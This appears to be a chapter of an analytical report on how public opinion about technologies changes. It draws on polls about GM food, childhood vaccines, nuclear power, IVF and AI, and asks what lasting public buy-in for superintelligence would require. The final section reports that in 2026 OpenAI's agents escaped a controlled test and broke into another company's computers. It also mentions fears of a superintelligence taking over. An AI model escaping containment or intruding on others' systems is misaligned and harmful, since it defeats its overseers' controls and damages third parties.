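The 2010 apple questions are more encouraging for gene editing, since they suggest that many opponents of GM food object less when the genes come from the same kind of plant. But interviewers had just explained the difference and described the benefit. In a public dispute, campaigners would contest both the difference and the benefit, and shoppers who had never heard of gene editing might first learn of it as a new kind of GM food.

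## An old consensus that weakens, as with vaccines

European shoppers had little chance to get used to GM food, but most Americans have received childhood vaccines and have taken their own children for them. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) has been routine in the United States since the 1970s. Long use did not make the majority supporting childhood vaccines secure. It was nearly unanimous in 2001 and has since shrunk by about a quarter.

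### Two falls in support

Gallup has asked Americans five times how important it is that parents get their children vaccinated. The table combines Gallup's results up to 2024 with those from October 2026, which come from WWNR's *More Americans call childhood vaccines extremely important, Gallup finds* (2026). The last three columns show the share of each political group who said "extremely" or "very" important.

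| Year | Extremely important | Very important | Combined | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 64% | 30% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| 2015 | 54% | 30% | 84% | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| 2019 | 58% | 26% | 84% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| 2024 | 40% | 29% | 69% | 54% | 65% | 94% |
| 2026 | 47% | 25% | 72% | – | – | – |

Support fell by 10 points some time between 2001 and 2015, with declines in both parties and every other group Gallup examined except people with postgraduate degrees. It fell by another 15 points between 2019 and 2024. This time it dropped by 25 points among Republicans and did not fall among Democrats.

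The partisan division is clearer when independents are counted with the party they lean towards. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, the share who said "extremely important" halved from 52 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2024, according to NY1 (2024), and this group accounted for almost all of the overall decline. Among Democrats and Democratic leaners, the share was 66 percent in 2001 and still about two-thirds in 2026.

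Both falls are much too large to be due to chance. The 2026 recovery is less certain. If the latest poll had Gallup's usual sample of about 1,000 people, the 7-point rise in "extremely important" is probably real, but the 3-point rise in the combined figure could be chance. The series has no readings between 2001 and 2015 or between 2019 and 2024, so we can't tell whether support fell gradually or suddenly.

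Support for vaccination has eroded but not reversed. Even in 2024, only 12 percent said vaccination was not very or not at all important. A rule requiring a simple majority in every poll would have been satisfied for 25 years, while one requiring 80 percent would have been satisfied until 2019 and then broken. But the *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "strong" public buy-in. If "strong" refers to how firmly people hold a view, the vaccine majority did disappear, since most Americans called vaccination extremely important in 2019 but fewer than half did in 2024 or 2026.

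### Support for requiring vaccination

Americans are less united on whether vaccination should be compulsory, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In October 2019, 82 percent told Pew Research Center that healthy children should have to get the MMR vaccine to attend public school, as Yam, Kikuchi and Pula report in *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025). Two months later, only 62 percent told Gallup that the government should require all parents to have their children vaccinated. Pew asked about a condition for attending school and mentioned the risk to other people, while Gallup gave the option that the government should "stay out of" the matter.

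Support then fell on both questions. Gallup's figure was 51 percent in July 2024, with 45 percent wanting the government to stay out. A 6-point lead in a poll of that size could be due to chance, so supporters of a requirement may not have outnumbered opponents. By October 2026 they were clearly ahead again, 56 percent to 40.

On Pew's question, support fell to 70 percent in 2023 and 69 percent in 2025. Republican support fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in 2025, while Democratic support stayed between 83 and 86 percent.

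Two polls from March 2026 show how hard it would be to tell whether a requirement has public buy-in. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 77 percent, including majorities across party lines, thought parents should have to vaccinate their children for school. But *More Americans doubt vaccine safety than trust it, POLITICO Poll finds* (2026) reports that more people prioritized the right to decide what goes into their bodies over preventing the spread of disease than the reverse. Some people presumably hold both views, since the first question was about schoolchildren and the second stated a general principle.

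Republican views on the number of vaccines vary just as much between polls. In February 2026, 55 percent of Republicans agreed that American children "are given too many vaccines they do not actually need", according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2026). A November poll put the figure at 30 percent, according to YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026). Some Republicans may have changed their minds between the polls, but the February poll's agree-or-disagree wording may also have raised its figure.

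### Why vaccination rates fell less than opinion

Childhood vaccination rates have changed much less than public opinion about vaccines. CIDRAP's *US childhood vaccination rates continue to fall, CDC data show* reports that 95.2 percent of American kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine in the 2019–20 school year. By 2025–26 the figure was 92.4 percent, according to CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low*. Uptake fell by about 3 points, while the share of adults who thought vaccination extremely or very important fell by 12 points during this period.

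The gap between opinion and behaviour already existed before the pandemic. In December 2019, only 77 percent of Americans with children under 18 told Gallup that vaccination was extremely or very important, though about 95 percent of that year's kindergartners had received the MMR vaccine. Many parents must have had their children vaccinated without considering it very important.

CBS News attributes the high vaccination rates largely to school rules. Every state requires certain vaccines for school, though most let parents claim an exemption for religious or other non-medical reasons. KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026) reports that 2.5 percent of kindergartners had an exemption in 2019–20. By 2025–26 the share had risen to 4.2 percent, with 17.5 percent in Idaho and less than 0.5 percent in Connecticut.

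Five states allow exemptions only for medical reasons. News-Press NOW reports that in 2024–25, the four with available figures were among only ten states where MMR coverage reached the federal target of 95 percent. States with strict laws may have more people who favour vaccination, but that doesn't easily explain what happened in Mississippi, where exemptions immediately jumped and MMR coverage fell by about 1 point after a federal court opened the way to religious exemptions in 2023. Opinion there is unlikely to have changed so abruptly, so the old law had probably been keeping some reluctant parents' children vaccinated.

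Kindergarten vaccination figures also lag behind opinion, because children usually get their first MMR dose years before they start school. A Reuters investigation reprinted in Ya Libnan's *How Kennedy let measles run wild in America* (2026) found that vaccination rates among preschool children had fallen sharply since early 2025. Uptake may therefore still be catching up with the change in opinion.

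Even a small fall in vaccination matters for measles, which spreads so easily that about 95 percent of people need to be vaccinated to prevent outbreaks. KUNC's *Colorado parents navigate vaccine concerns* (2026) gives 285 cases nationwide in 2024, 2,289 in 2025 and more than 6,000 by late November 2026. On 17 November, the Pan American Health Organization announced that the United States had lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000. This means the same strain had spread without a break for at least a year (Rozansky, *U.S. loses measles elimination status*, 2026). A vaccination rate of 92 percent would count as overwhelming support in any poll, but it is too low to prevent measles outbreaks.

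### Britain after the 1998 MMR paper

British law does not require children to have vaccines, so a loss of confidence can reduce uptake more directly. In February 1998 the Lancet, a medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and twelve colleagues about twelve children with bowel disease and developmental problems. The paper raised the possibility of a link between these conditions and the MMR vaccine but did not claim to prove one. At a press conference, Wakefield recommended separate vaccines instead of the combined one.

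According to National Health Service figures for England, about 91 percent of children had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday in 1997–98. Uptake slipped to 88 percent the following year, stayed close to that for a while, then fell to 80 percent by 2003–04. Most of the decline came several years after the paper, as newspapers kept covering the story, especially in the winter of 2001–02, when the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine.

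Uptake of the routine vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough stayed at about 94 percent throughout, so British parents had evidently lost confidence in one vaccine rather than in vaccination as a whole.

In early 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in the Sunday Times that Wakefield had received money to help lawyers suing vaccine makers on behalf of parents. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors then withdrew the suggestion of a link. Uptake began to rise the following year, well before the Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. It passed 90 percent again in 2011–12 and reached almost 93 percent two years later. Uptake had fallen for six years and took about eight to return to its earlier level. So confidence recovered more slowly than it fell, though the difference is smaller than Slovic's account of trust might suggest.

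Uptake has gradually fallen again since 2013–14, to about 89 percent in 2023–24, without a new scare of similar size. Health officials have blamed practical problems, such as difficulty getting an appointment, as well as doubts about vaccines, so this decline is weaker evidence of a change in opinion than the earlier one.

### Forgotten diseases and false alarms

A common explanation for weakening support is that successful vaccines remove the diseases that made people want them. "Vaccines are often victims of their own success," Jyoti Pathak, a dean at Arizona State University, says in *Back-to-back Measles Deaths Is Our New Reality* (2026). Parents who have never seen measles pay more attention to possible side effects. A Colorado woman whose father-in-law used a wheelchair after polio told KUNC that younger parents "never went to a cemetery and put flowers on all the graves of children".

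This would produce a slow decline across the whole population, which is roughly what happened between 2001 and 2015. It cannot explain the later fall, because measles was as rare for Democrats as for Republicans before 2024.

If forgetting the disease were the main cause, outbreaks should restore support. Gallup (2015) polled just after a relatively large measles outbreak, yet support was 10 points lower than in 2001. The much larger outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 may have had some effect, since more people now call vaccination extremely important. But among Republicans and those leaning Republican, 27 percent said so in 2026, only a point more than in 2024. Most Americans may still not feel threatened, as YouGov found in November 2026 that few were worried about measles affecting their own family.

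The false claim that vaccines cause autism explains the first fall in support better than the second. In 2001, 39 percent of Americans said they had heard at least a fair amount about the disadvantages of childhood vaccines. That share rose to 73 percent in 2015 and 79 percent in 2019, then fell to 63 percent in 2024. Support therefore fell most when people reported hearing less about the disadvantages, though they may not remember accurately.

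Even after the first fall, only 6 percent of people in 2015 believed that certain vaccines cause autism, but 52 percent were unsure. The belief was no more common among people who had heard a lot about the disadvantages of vaccines. A false alarm may do more damage by making people uncertain than by convincing them, and uncertain people may be easier to reassure, as many British parents eventually were.

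More people have since come to believe the claim. In October 2026, Gallup found that 16 percent believed it and 38 percent were unsure, so fewer than half rejected it. A month later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute, found that 17 percent believed it and 64 percent rejected it, according to Cadena 3's *Estados Unidos pierde el estatus de eliminación de sarampión tras 25 años* (2026). The polls differ mainly in how many people took no side.

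### Party leaders and pandemic rules

Only something that affected Republicans and Democrats differently can explain the fall after 2019. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the best-known account of how opinion divides by party. People who follow politics closely hear more of what political leaders and commentators say, and tend to reject arguments they recognise as coming from the other side. They answer pollsters from whatever considerations come to mind. As a result, attentive people in both parties come to share a view while their leaders agree, and move apart when their leaders disagree.

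The timing of the split is broadly consistent with this, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime campaigner against vaccines who is often blamed, could not have caused most of the decline as health secretary. He took office in early 2025, and Republican support had already collapsed in Gallup's July 2024 poll and hardly changed in the next one. He may have kept it low, and Republican support for school requirements did fall from 57 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in 2025.

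Republican leaders and commentators already disagreed publicly about vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Ya Libnan, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, urged residents to get the vaccine and accused conservative pundits of "literally killing their supporters" by attacking it. Five years later, during a large measles outbreak in his state, he said little about vaccination.

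Opinion on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, changed even faster after its leadership changed. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation found that trust in its health recommendations fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats between spring 2025 and spring 2026, while rising from 63 to 67 percent among Republicans. Democrats may have been responding to the CDC's new advice as well as its new leaders, because the administration had cut the list of recommended childhood vaccines. The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. KFF (2026) found that 55 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC for information about vaccines in January 2026.

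Democrats lost trust in the CDC but not confidence in vaccines, so they were evidently relying on someone else's judgement. They may have turned to doctors' organisations. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines* (2026) reports a poll in which 35 percent of Americans had more confidence in the American Academy of Pediatrics than in the CDC, and only 8 percent had more in the CDC.

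Another possibility is that few people changed their minds about vaccines, but many sceptics became Republicans. That could have widened the gap between the parties, but it would not have changed total support, which fell by 15 points. A panel survey could show how many people switched parties and how many changed their view of vaccines. It could also test Zaller's most distinctive prediction, that people who follow politics most closely moved furthest apart. Gallup's published tables cannot be used to test that prediction, because they break down the answers by party and by education but not by both together.

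Resistance to pandemic rules is the other explanation that fits the timing. Many Americans resented school closures and COVID-19 vaccine mandates, and some may have come to object to all compulsory vaccination. Support for school MMR requirements was the same in 2019 as in 2016, but had fallen 12 points when Pew next asked in 2023.

Yam and colleagues also found that 78 percent of Republicans still thought the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks in 2025, though only 52 percent supported requiring it for school. So at least a quarter of Republicans must have thought the vaccine worthwhile but did not support requiring it. The pandemic does not seem to have made Americans as a whole doubt childhood vaccines at first. The share of all adults who called them "very safe" rose from 54 percent in 2019 to 70 percent in 2022, then fell to 57 percent by 2026.

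But objections to compulsion don't fully explain the decline. Republican support also fell sharply on Gallup's question about the importance of vaccination, which did not mention any requirement. The share of Republicans who thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 13 percent in 2019 to 32 percent in 2024.

The polls cannot separate the effect of the mandates from the effect of politicians who urged their supporters to oppose them, because both acted in the same years and mostly on the same people. Either way, the majority for childhood vaccination shrank even though no one had discovered that the vaccines were less safe or effective than people had believed. Public support for superintelligence could weaken in the same way if it depended on the two parties agreeing, even if the scientific consensus on its safety did not change.

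## Generational replacement as a source of change

American support for childhood vaccination fell so quickly after 2019 that many people must have changed their minds. Over several decades, overall support can also shift through cohort replacement, as younger people with different views replace those who die. People who expect opposition to a technology to die out with the generation that holds it are relying on this process.

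### What an age gap can mean

In March 2026, Gallup found that 50 percent of American adults under 35 favoured a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 39 percent of those aged 55 and over. There are at least two possible explanations for this gap. It could be an age effect, meaning that young people mind a local plant less because of their stage of life and would become more reluctant as they grew older. For instance, fewer of them may own a home that could lose value. It could also be a cohort effect, a lasting difference between people born since about 1990 and those born before about 1971, perhaps because the younger group grew up hearing about climate change.

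If the gap is an age effect, generational replacement will not change overall support, because each generation will grow reluctant as it ages. Support will rise as the younger generation takes over if the gap is instead a cohort effect. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from one survey, because everyone of the same age in a given year belongs to the same cohort.

Repeated surveys add a third possible influence, the period effect, which reaches all ages at about the same time. Suppose support changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. Now add any number *k* to *a* and to *c*, and subtract it from *p*. The predictions stay exactly the same, because the three changes cancel:

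*k* × age − *k* × survey year + *k* × (survey year − age) = 0

More data will not determine *k*, since every value fits equally well. Researchers have to make an assumption to choose one. Surveys can still show departures from a steady trend, such as a jump at all ages in one year, or a group of birth years that stands out from its neighbours on both sides.

| Method | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|
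| Follow people born in the same years through repeated surveys | Either ageing or the passage of time has no effect of its own |
| Compare the same age group in different decades | Either the period or the year of birth has no effect |
| Fit a statistical model with all three effects | A restriction, for example that two neighbouring cohorts are alike |
| Compare people of the same age in places where an event did and did not happen | Opinion in those places would otherwise have been similar |

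A panel survey has the same limitation as the first method, because its members grow a year older with every calendar year.

### How fast replacement works

It is easier to say how much of a change came from replacement than to say why people changed. Let *r* be the share of adults who leave the population between two surveys, and suppose that equally many enter it. Support is *L* among those who leave and *E* among those who enter. Among people present at both surveys it moves from *S*₁ to *S*₂. Then:

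change in total support = (1 − *r*)(*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *r*(*E* − *L*)

Change in public opinion can be split into change within cohorts, which combines ageing and period effects, and change from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Repeated cross-sectional surveys are enough to estimate both if the people who died held much the same views as others born in the same years, though migration complicates the calculation a little.

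Someone who reaches 18 and lives to about 80 spends 62 years as an adult, so about 1.6 percent of the adult population is replaced each year, or 16 percent in ten years. If support for a technology is 30 points higher among people turning 18 than among those who die, replacement raises overall support by 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points in a decade. Two polls of 1,000 people would have to be taken more than nine years apart to distinguish this change from chance.

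Accidents change opinion far faster than generational replacement does. Opposition to nuclear power in Yugoslavia rose by 36 points within three months of Chernobyl. Replacement at half a point a year would have taken about 75 years to produce the same rise.

The calculation also shows that replacement could change total support for a technology by at most about 1.6 points a year, even if everyone who left the population had opposed it and everyone who entered supported it. The table applies this limit to four changes described in earlier sections.

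| Change in opinion | Size (points) | Most that replacement could explain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US support for more nuclear plants, 2020–2025 | +16 | 8 |
| Americans calling childhood vaccination extremely or very important, 2019–2024 | −15 | 7 |
| Support for GM food in 12 EU countries, 1996–2010 | −24 | 22 |
| Australian approval of IVF, 1981–2001 | +9 | 32 |

Real generation gaps are much smaller than 100 points, so replacement presumably contributed far less than these limits. Only the rise in support for IVF could plausibly be due mostly to replacement, and only if young Australians were about 28 points more favourable than the people they replaced.

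### Two American age gaps that point in opposite directions

Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 61 percent of Republicans under 30 favoured building more nuclear plants, compared with 75 percent of those aged 65 and over. In Gallup's poll, younger people were more favourable than older people. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each cite one of these polls to argue that generational replacement will move opinion their way.

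The polls are compatible because they asked different questions of different groups. Pew's figures cover only Republicans and Republican-leaning adults, while Gallup's cover all adults. In March 2026, Gallup also asked whether the country should put more emphasis on nuclear power. Forty percent of adults under 35 said yes, compared with 51 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 44 percent of those 55 and over. Young Americans seem less troubled than older ones by a plant nearby, but no keener on nuclear power as a national policy.

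The 11-point gap over local plants may also be partly due to chance. Gallup does not give the size of each age group in that poll, but a poll of the same size in 2024 included only 172 people under 35. With a group that small, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 10 points.

Generational replacement would not move the national total much through any of these gaps. If they were entirely cohort effects, support for a local plant would rise by less than 2 points in a decade on Gallup's figures, and support among Republicans would fall by about 2 points on Pew's. Republican support actually rose by 16 points in five years. Gallup found almost no age gap on building an AI data centre nearby, with 25 percent of adults under 35 and 28 percent of those 55 and over in favour.

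### People who were young at the time of Chernobyl

Many political scientists think that people form lasting attitudes in their late teens and early twenties and change them less afterwards. If so, people who were that age during the Chernobyl accident in 1986 might have remained more opposed to nuclear power than older or younger people.

Younger people seem to have been more upset by the Chernobyl accident at first. Hüppe and Janke, in *The nuclear plant accident in chernobyl experienced by men and women*, questioned a new group every year from May 1986 to May 1991. Those aged 18 to 39 showed more emotional concern than those aged 40 to 59, and the effects of the accident were still noticeable after five years.

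Sweden has the best record of what happened later. The SOM Institute, a survey organisation at the University of Gothenburg, has asked Swedes about the long-term future of nuclear power every year since 1986. Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand (2026) report in *Gör Sverige kärnkraftsstort igen* that, a few months after Chernobyl, 75 percent wanted to phase out nuclear power and 12 percent wanted to keep using it. By 2025, 30 percent wanted to phase it out and 49 percent wanted to keep using it. The table shows the share of each age group who wanted to keep using it.

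| Age | 2010 | 2011 | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–29 | 30% | 21% | 37% | 45% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 36% | 41% | 51% | 45% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 38% | 41% | 59% | 56% |
| 65–90 | 49% | 40% | 40% | 56% | 50% |

Support fell in every age group in 2011, the year of Fukushima, though the 2-point fall among those aged 50 to 64 could easily be due to chance. Support rose in every group in 2022. Changes that occur across all age groups within a year are period effects.

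Swedes aged 50 to 64 in 2025 had been 11 to 25 at the time of the Chernobyl accident, yet they were the age group most favourable to nuclear power. They might have been even more favourable without the accident, but they did not remain an anti-nuclear generation.

The youngest group, by contrast, had the lowest support in almost every year from 2010 to 2025, even though everyone in it in 2010 had aged out by 2025. Holmberg and colleagues add that young Swedes were also less positive in the 1980s. This looks much more like an age effect than a cohort effect, although young people may just be more likely to have no opinion, which lowers their percentage in favour.

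Support for nuclear power was higher in every age group in 2025 than in 2010, so a forecast from the 2010 figures would have been wrong. In 2010 the oldest group was 19 points more favourable than the youngest, which suggested that generational replacement would lower support by 4 to 5 points by 2025.

Chernobyl may still have had lasting effects that average opinion does not show. Local rainfall determined how much fallout landed on each Swedish municipality. In *Inventing Green*, Mehic (2026) compared these amounts with patents from 1967 to 2021 and found that exposure early in life influenced what people worked on as inventors decades later.

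Evidence from Denmark gives the theory of formative years more support. Campaigners there fought plans for nuclear power from about 1975 until 1985, when parliament dropped it from energy planning. The subject then almost disappeared from politics until 2022. In autumn that year, Hedegaard and Kongshøj asked Danes whether nuclear power would be necessary to meet the country's future energy needs. *Atomkraft, ja tak?* (2025) analyses 3,777 answers by year of birth.

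Danes born between 1950 and 1970, who were aged 15 to 25 at some point during the campaign, were 0.3 points more opposed to nuclear power on a five-point scale than those born between 1990 and 2004. Danes born before 1950 did not differ from the youngest group. If ageing alone explained this pattern, the oldest should have been the most opposed. Surveys from 1979 and 1981 also fit the cohort explanation, since young Danes were already less favourable to nuclear power than older Danes.

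Hedegaard and Kongshøj acknowledge that one survey cannot separate a cohort effect from the alternatives. They did not preregister their hypotheses, and other researchers define the formative years differently, from as early as 12 to as late as 29. About half of the 1950–1970 cohort was between 16 and 25 at the time of the Chernobyl accident, so the accident may explain some of the campaign's apparent influence.

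Hedegaard and Kongshøj found that among Danes born between 1950 and 1970, left-wing voters were 1.55 points more opposed to nuclear power than centre-right voters, but in the youngest cohort the difference was only 0.44 points. They think older left-wing voters first encountered nuclear power as an environmental danger, and younger ones as a possible answer to climate change. What people heard about the technology when they were young may matter more than whether an accident happened at the time.

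It isn't clear why Danes who were young in those decades stayed opposed when Swedes did not. Swedes may have had to keep reconsidering because their country had reactors and politicians kept arguing about them, whereas Danes could go almost forty years without reconsidering their opinions. The two surveys also asked different questions.

In Japan, the Fukushima accident seems to have affected the generations in the opposite way from what the theory suggests. Kitada (2024), in *Factors Showing That Young Japanese Are More Positive*, found that young people were more favourable to nuclear power than older people after the accident, and attributed this to differences in how each age group's attitudes had changed since then. Web surveys of people in their twenties and sixties suggested that the younger group followed the news less and knew fewer negative facts about nuclear power.

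It is easy to overstate how much the loss of people who remember an accident explains such gaps. According to The Moscow Times (2019), the share of Russians who thought a second Chernobyl could happen in the coming years fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 30 percent in 2019. A sociologist at Levada, which ran the poll, said that "the generation that remembers the accident is disappearing". But at 1.6 percent a year, replacement could have produced at most 30 of those 39 points, even if everyone who died had expected another accident and none of the young adults who replaced them did. Many Russians who remembered Chernobyl must have stopped expecting it to happen again.

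### Vaccines, biotechnology and formative years

The strongest tests of whether formative years shape later opinion compare people of the same age whose countries had different experiences. In *Revenge of the Experts*, Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka (2020) combined a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries with a record of epidemics since 1970. People who had lived through an epidemic in their own country between the ages of 18 and 25 trusted scientists less than others did, viewed vaccines more negatively and vaccinated their children at lower rates, but their opinion of science as an endeavour was no lower.

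*Natural Disasters and Preferences for the Environment*, a similar study of environmental attitudes, found that experiencing a disaster between the ages of 18 and 25 made people more favourable to environmental protection, while disasters at other ages tended not to change their beliefs. Both studies still assume that countries or regions hit by an epidemic or a disaster would otherwise have produced generations similar to those elsewhere. That assumption could fail if, for example, poor government both worsened an epidemic and reduced trust in scientists.

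If COVID-19 had the same effect in the United States, Americans who were 18 to 25 in 2020 should be more doubtful about vaccines than other adults. There was little sign of this in July 2024, when Gallup found that 76 percent of adults under 35 called childhood vaccination extremely or very important, compared with 57 percent of those aged 35 to 54 and 75 percent of those 55 and over. Adults aged 35 to 54 were also the most likely to think vaccines more dangerous than the diseases they prevent, at 27 percent, compared with 11 percent of younger adults and 19 percent of older ones.

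These figures count against the idea that support falls mainly because people forget the diseases. The youngest adults were the least likely to remember measles as a common illness, yet they valued vaccination as much as the oldest did. The low figure among people aged 35 to 54 could be an age effect, since many of them have children at school and must deal with vaccine rules. It could also be a cohort effect, because many people born between 1970 and 1989 became parents while the false claim that vaccines cause autism was spreading.

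Generational replacement currently makes almost no difference to support for vaccines, because the youngest and oldest adults have similar views. If the scepticism of adults in between is a cohort effect, replacement would begin to raise support when they reach old age, a few decades from now.

*Decomposing the effects of time on the social acceptability of biotechnology* (Rousseliere and Rousselière, 2016) fitted models with age, period, cohort and country effects to Eurobarometer surveys from 1991 onwards. It concluded that people's stage of life was important, and found similar results in different subsets of the data. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because models that rely on the same restriction can all be wrong in the same way. If that conclusion is right, waiting for a new generation would not make Europe more favourable to GM food, because young people's views would change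 as they aged.

### Whose consent counts when the people who gave it are gone

Replacement also creates a problem for any rule based on public buy-in, even when support never falls. If 60 percent of adults approve a technology and supporters die at the same rate as other adults, the surviving supporters would make up less than half of the adult population after about ten and a half years. After 31 years, half of all adults would be people who were children or not yet born when the decision was made.

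Thomas Jefferson did a similar calculation in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using French mortality tables, he worked out that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. He argued that every law should lapse after that time, because the dead have no right to govern the living. He thought a later majority's power to repeal laws was an inadequate safeguard, since determined minorities can obstruct repeal.

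Madison replied that laws with fixed expiry dates would leave people unsure of their property and rights as each date approached. He also thought the living owed something for improvements earlier generations had made for their benefit, and that people who do not oppose an existing law can be assumed to accept it. Similar arguments apply to technology. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, so few would invest in one if each new generation had to approve it again.

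Madison's last argument is weaker for a technology that people have grown up with. The young Japanese in Kitada's study tended to be indifferent to nuclear power and to regard it as an acceptable status quo. If indifference counted as consent, approval for a technology would grow just because it stayed in use, as fewer people would remember having a choice. But people who grow up with a technology know more about how it works in practice than those who first approved it, who had only predictions to go on.

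Renewing consent is worthwhile only if the public can still refuse. If a superintelligence took over, as Tegmark fears, later generations could never refuse it, whereas they could still lift a prohibition. This is a reason to require broader or longer-lasting support before approving superintelligence.

Turnover is also a poor guide to how often the public should be consulted, because opinion can change much faster than the population. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden decided to phase out nuclear power. According to Holmberg and colleagues, support for a phase-out fell from 57 to 34 percent between 1998 and 2003, as Sweden was beginning to close its Barsebäck plant, and the public did not support the closure. Only about 8 percent of adults would have been replaced in those five years, so consulting the public once in a generation could have missed the change.

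## Public opinion on AI and superintelligence so far

American pollsters have repeated questions about artificial intelligence for only about five years. In that time, about 8 percent of the adult population has been replaced as people died and others reached adulthood. Concern about AI has grown by more than this replacement could explain, so many people must have changed their minds. Most of these questions are about AI in general. There are fewer polls on superintelligence, and their wording differs.

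### Five years of repeated questions

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Its figures by age come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and its figures by party come from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), which counts independents with the party they lean towards.

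| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 49 | 56 |

Almost all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the total increased by 14 points in under eight months. This is the most abrupt change in these polls, but no accident preceded it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks before the December survey, but concern in that survey was still about the same as in 2021. Pew did not ask the question again until the summer, so concern may have risen within a few weeks or gradually over the whole period.

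Since 2023, overall concern about AI among Americans has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The youngest adults were 19 points less concerned than the oldest in 2023, and three years later the gap was 4 points. A forecaster in 2023 might have predicted that concern would fall as younger generations replaced older ones, but that prediction would have relied on an age gap that mostly disappeared within three years.

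The 2021 result is not strictly comparable with the later ones. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew later dropped that definition. The change cannot explain the jump after 2022, because the wording was the same before and after the jump. But by 2023 many people asked about "AI" were presumably thinking of chatbots, so the same question may have meant something different to them.

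Gallup's series is less steady than Pew's. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. In Quinnipiac University's telephone polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

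The level of support depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that recruited respondents at random. Only 9 percent gave the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's latest surveys, which let people say the good and bad were equal. Ipsos offered no middle answer in October 2026, and 42 percent called AI good for society while 57 percent called it bad. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

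These series cover only the United States. Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026 and found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). One survey cannot show whether that pessimism is growing.

### Growing use has not reduced concern

According to the familiarity hypothesis, concern should fall as people get used to AI. Tynes (2026), in *Pew*, reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, up from roughly a third two years earlier. Over those two years, concern in Pew's series went from 51 to 52 percent. A Fox News poll, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The share using AI at least monthly had also risen, by 6 points since June.

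People who use AI are less negative about it than people who don't. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62 percent of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this difference doesn't show that using AI changes people's minds. Kahan and colleagues found a similar pattern with nanotechnology, where people who already liked new technologies were more likely to learn about them.

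Young adults fit the familiarity hypothesis least well, since they use AI more than older people do and their concern has risen most. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who said AI did more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. One likely reason is worry about work, as the share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent in a single year. Using AI can also expose its drawbacks, and young adults are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity as to say that they help it.

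AI also differs from IVF in that its users can benefit personally while worrying about its effect on everyone else. Couples who conceived through IVF had little reason to fear losing their jobs because other people used it too. In the Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 50 percent said AI was good for them personally, while 42 percent said it was good for society.

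### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed several security incidents and paused some of their training. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's computers. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly, fearing that AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. By 20 September, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news about those calls, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

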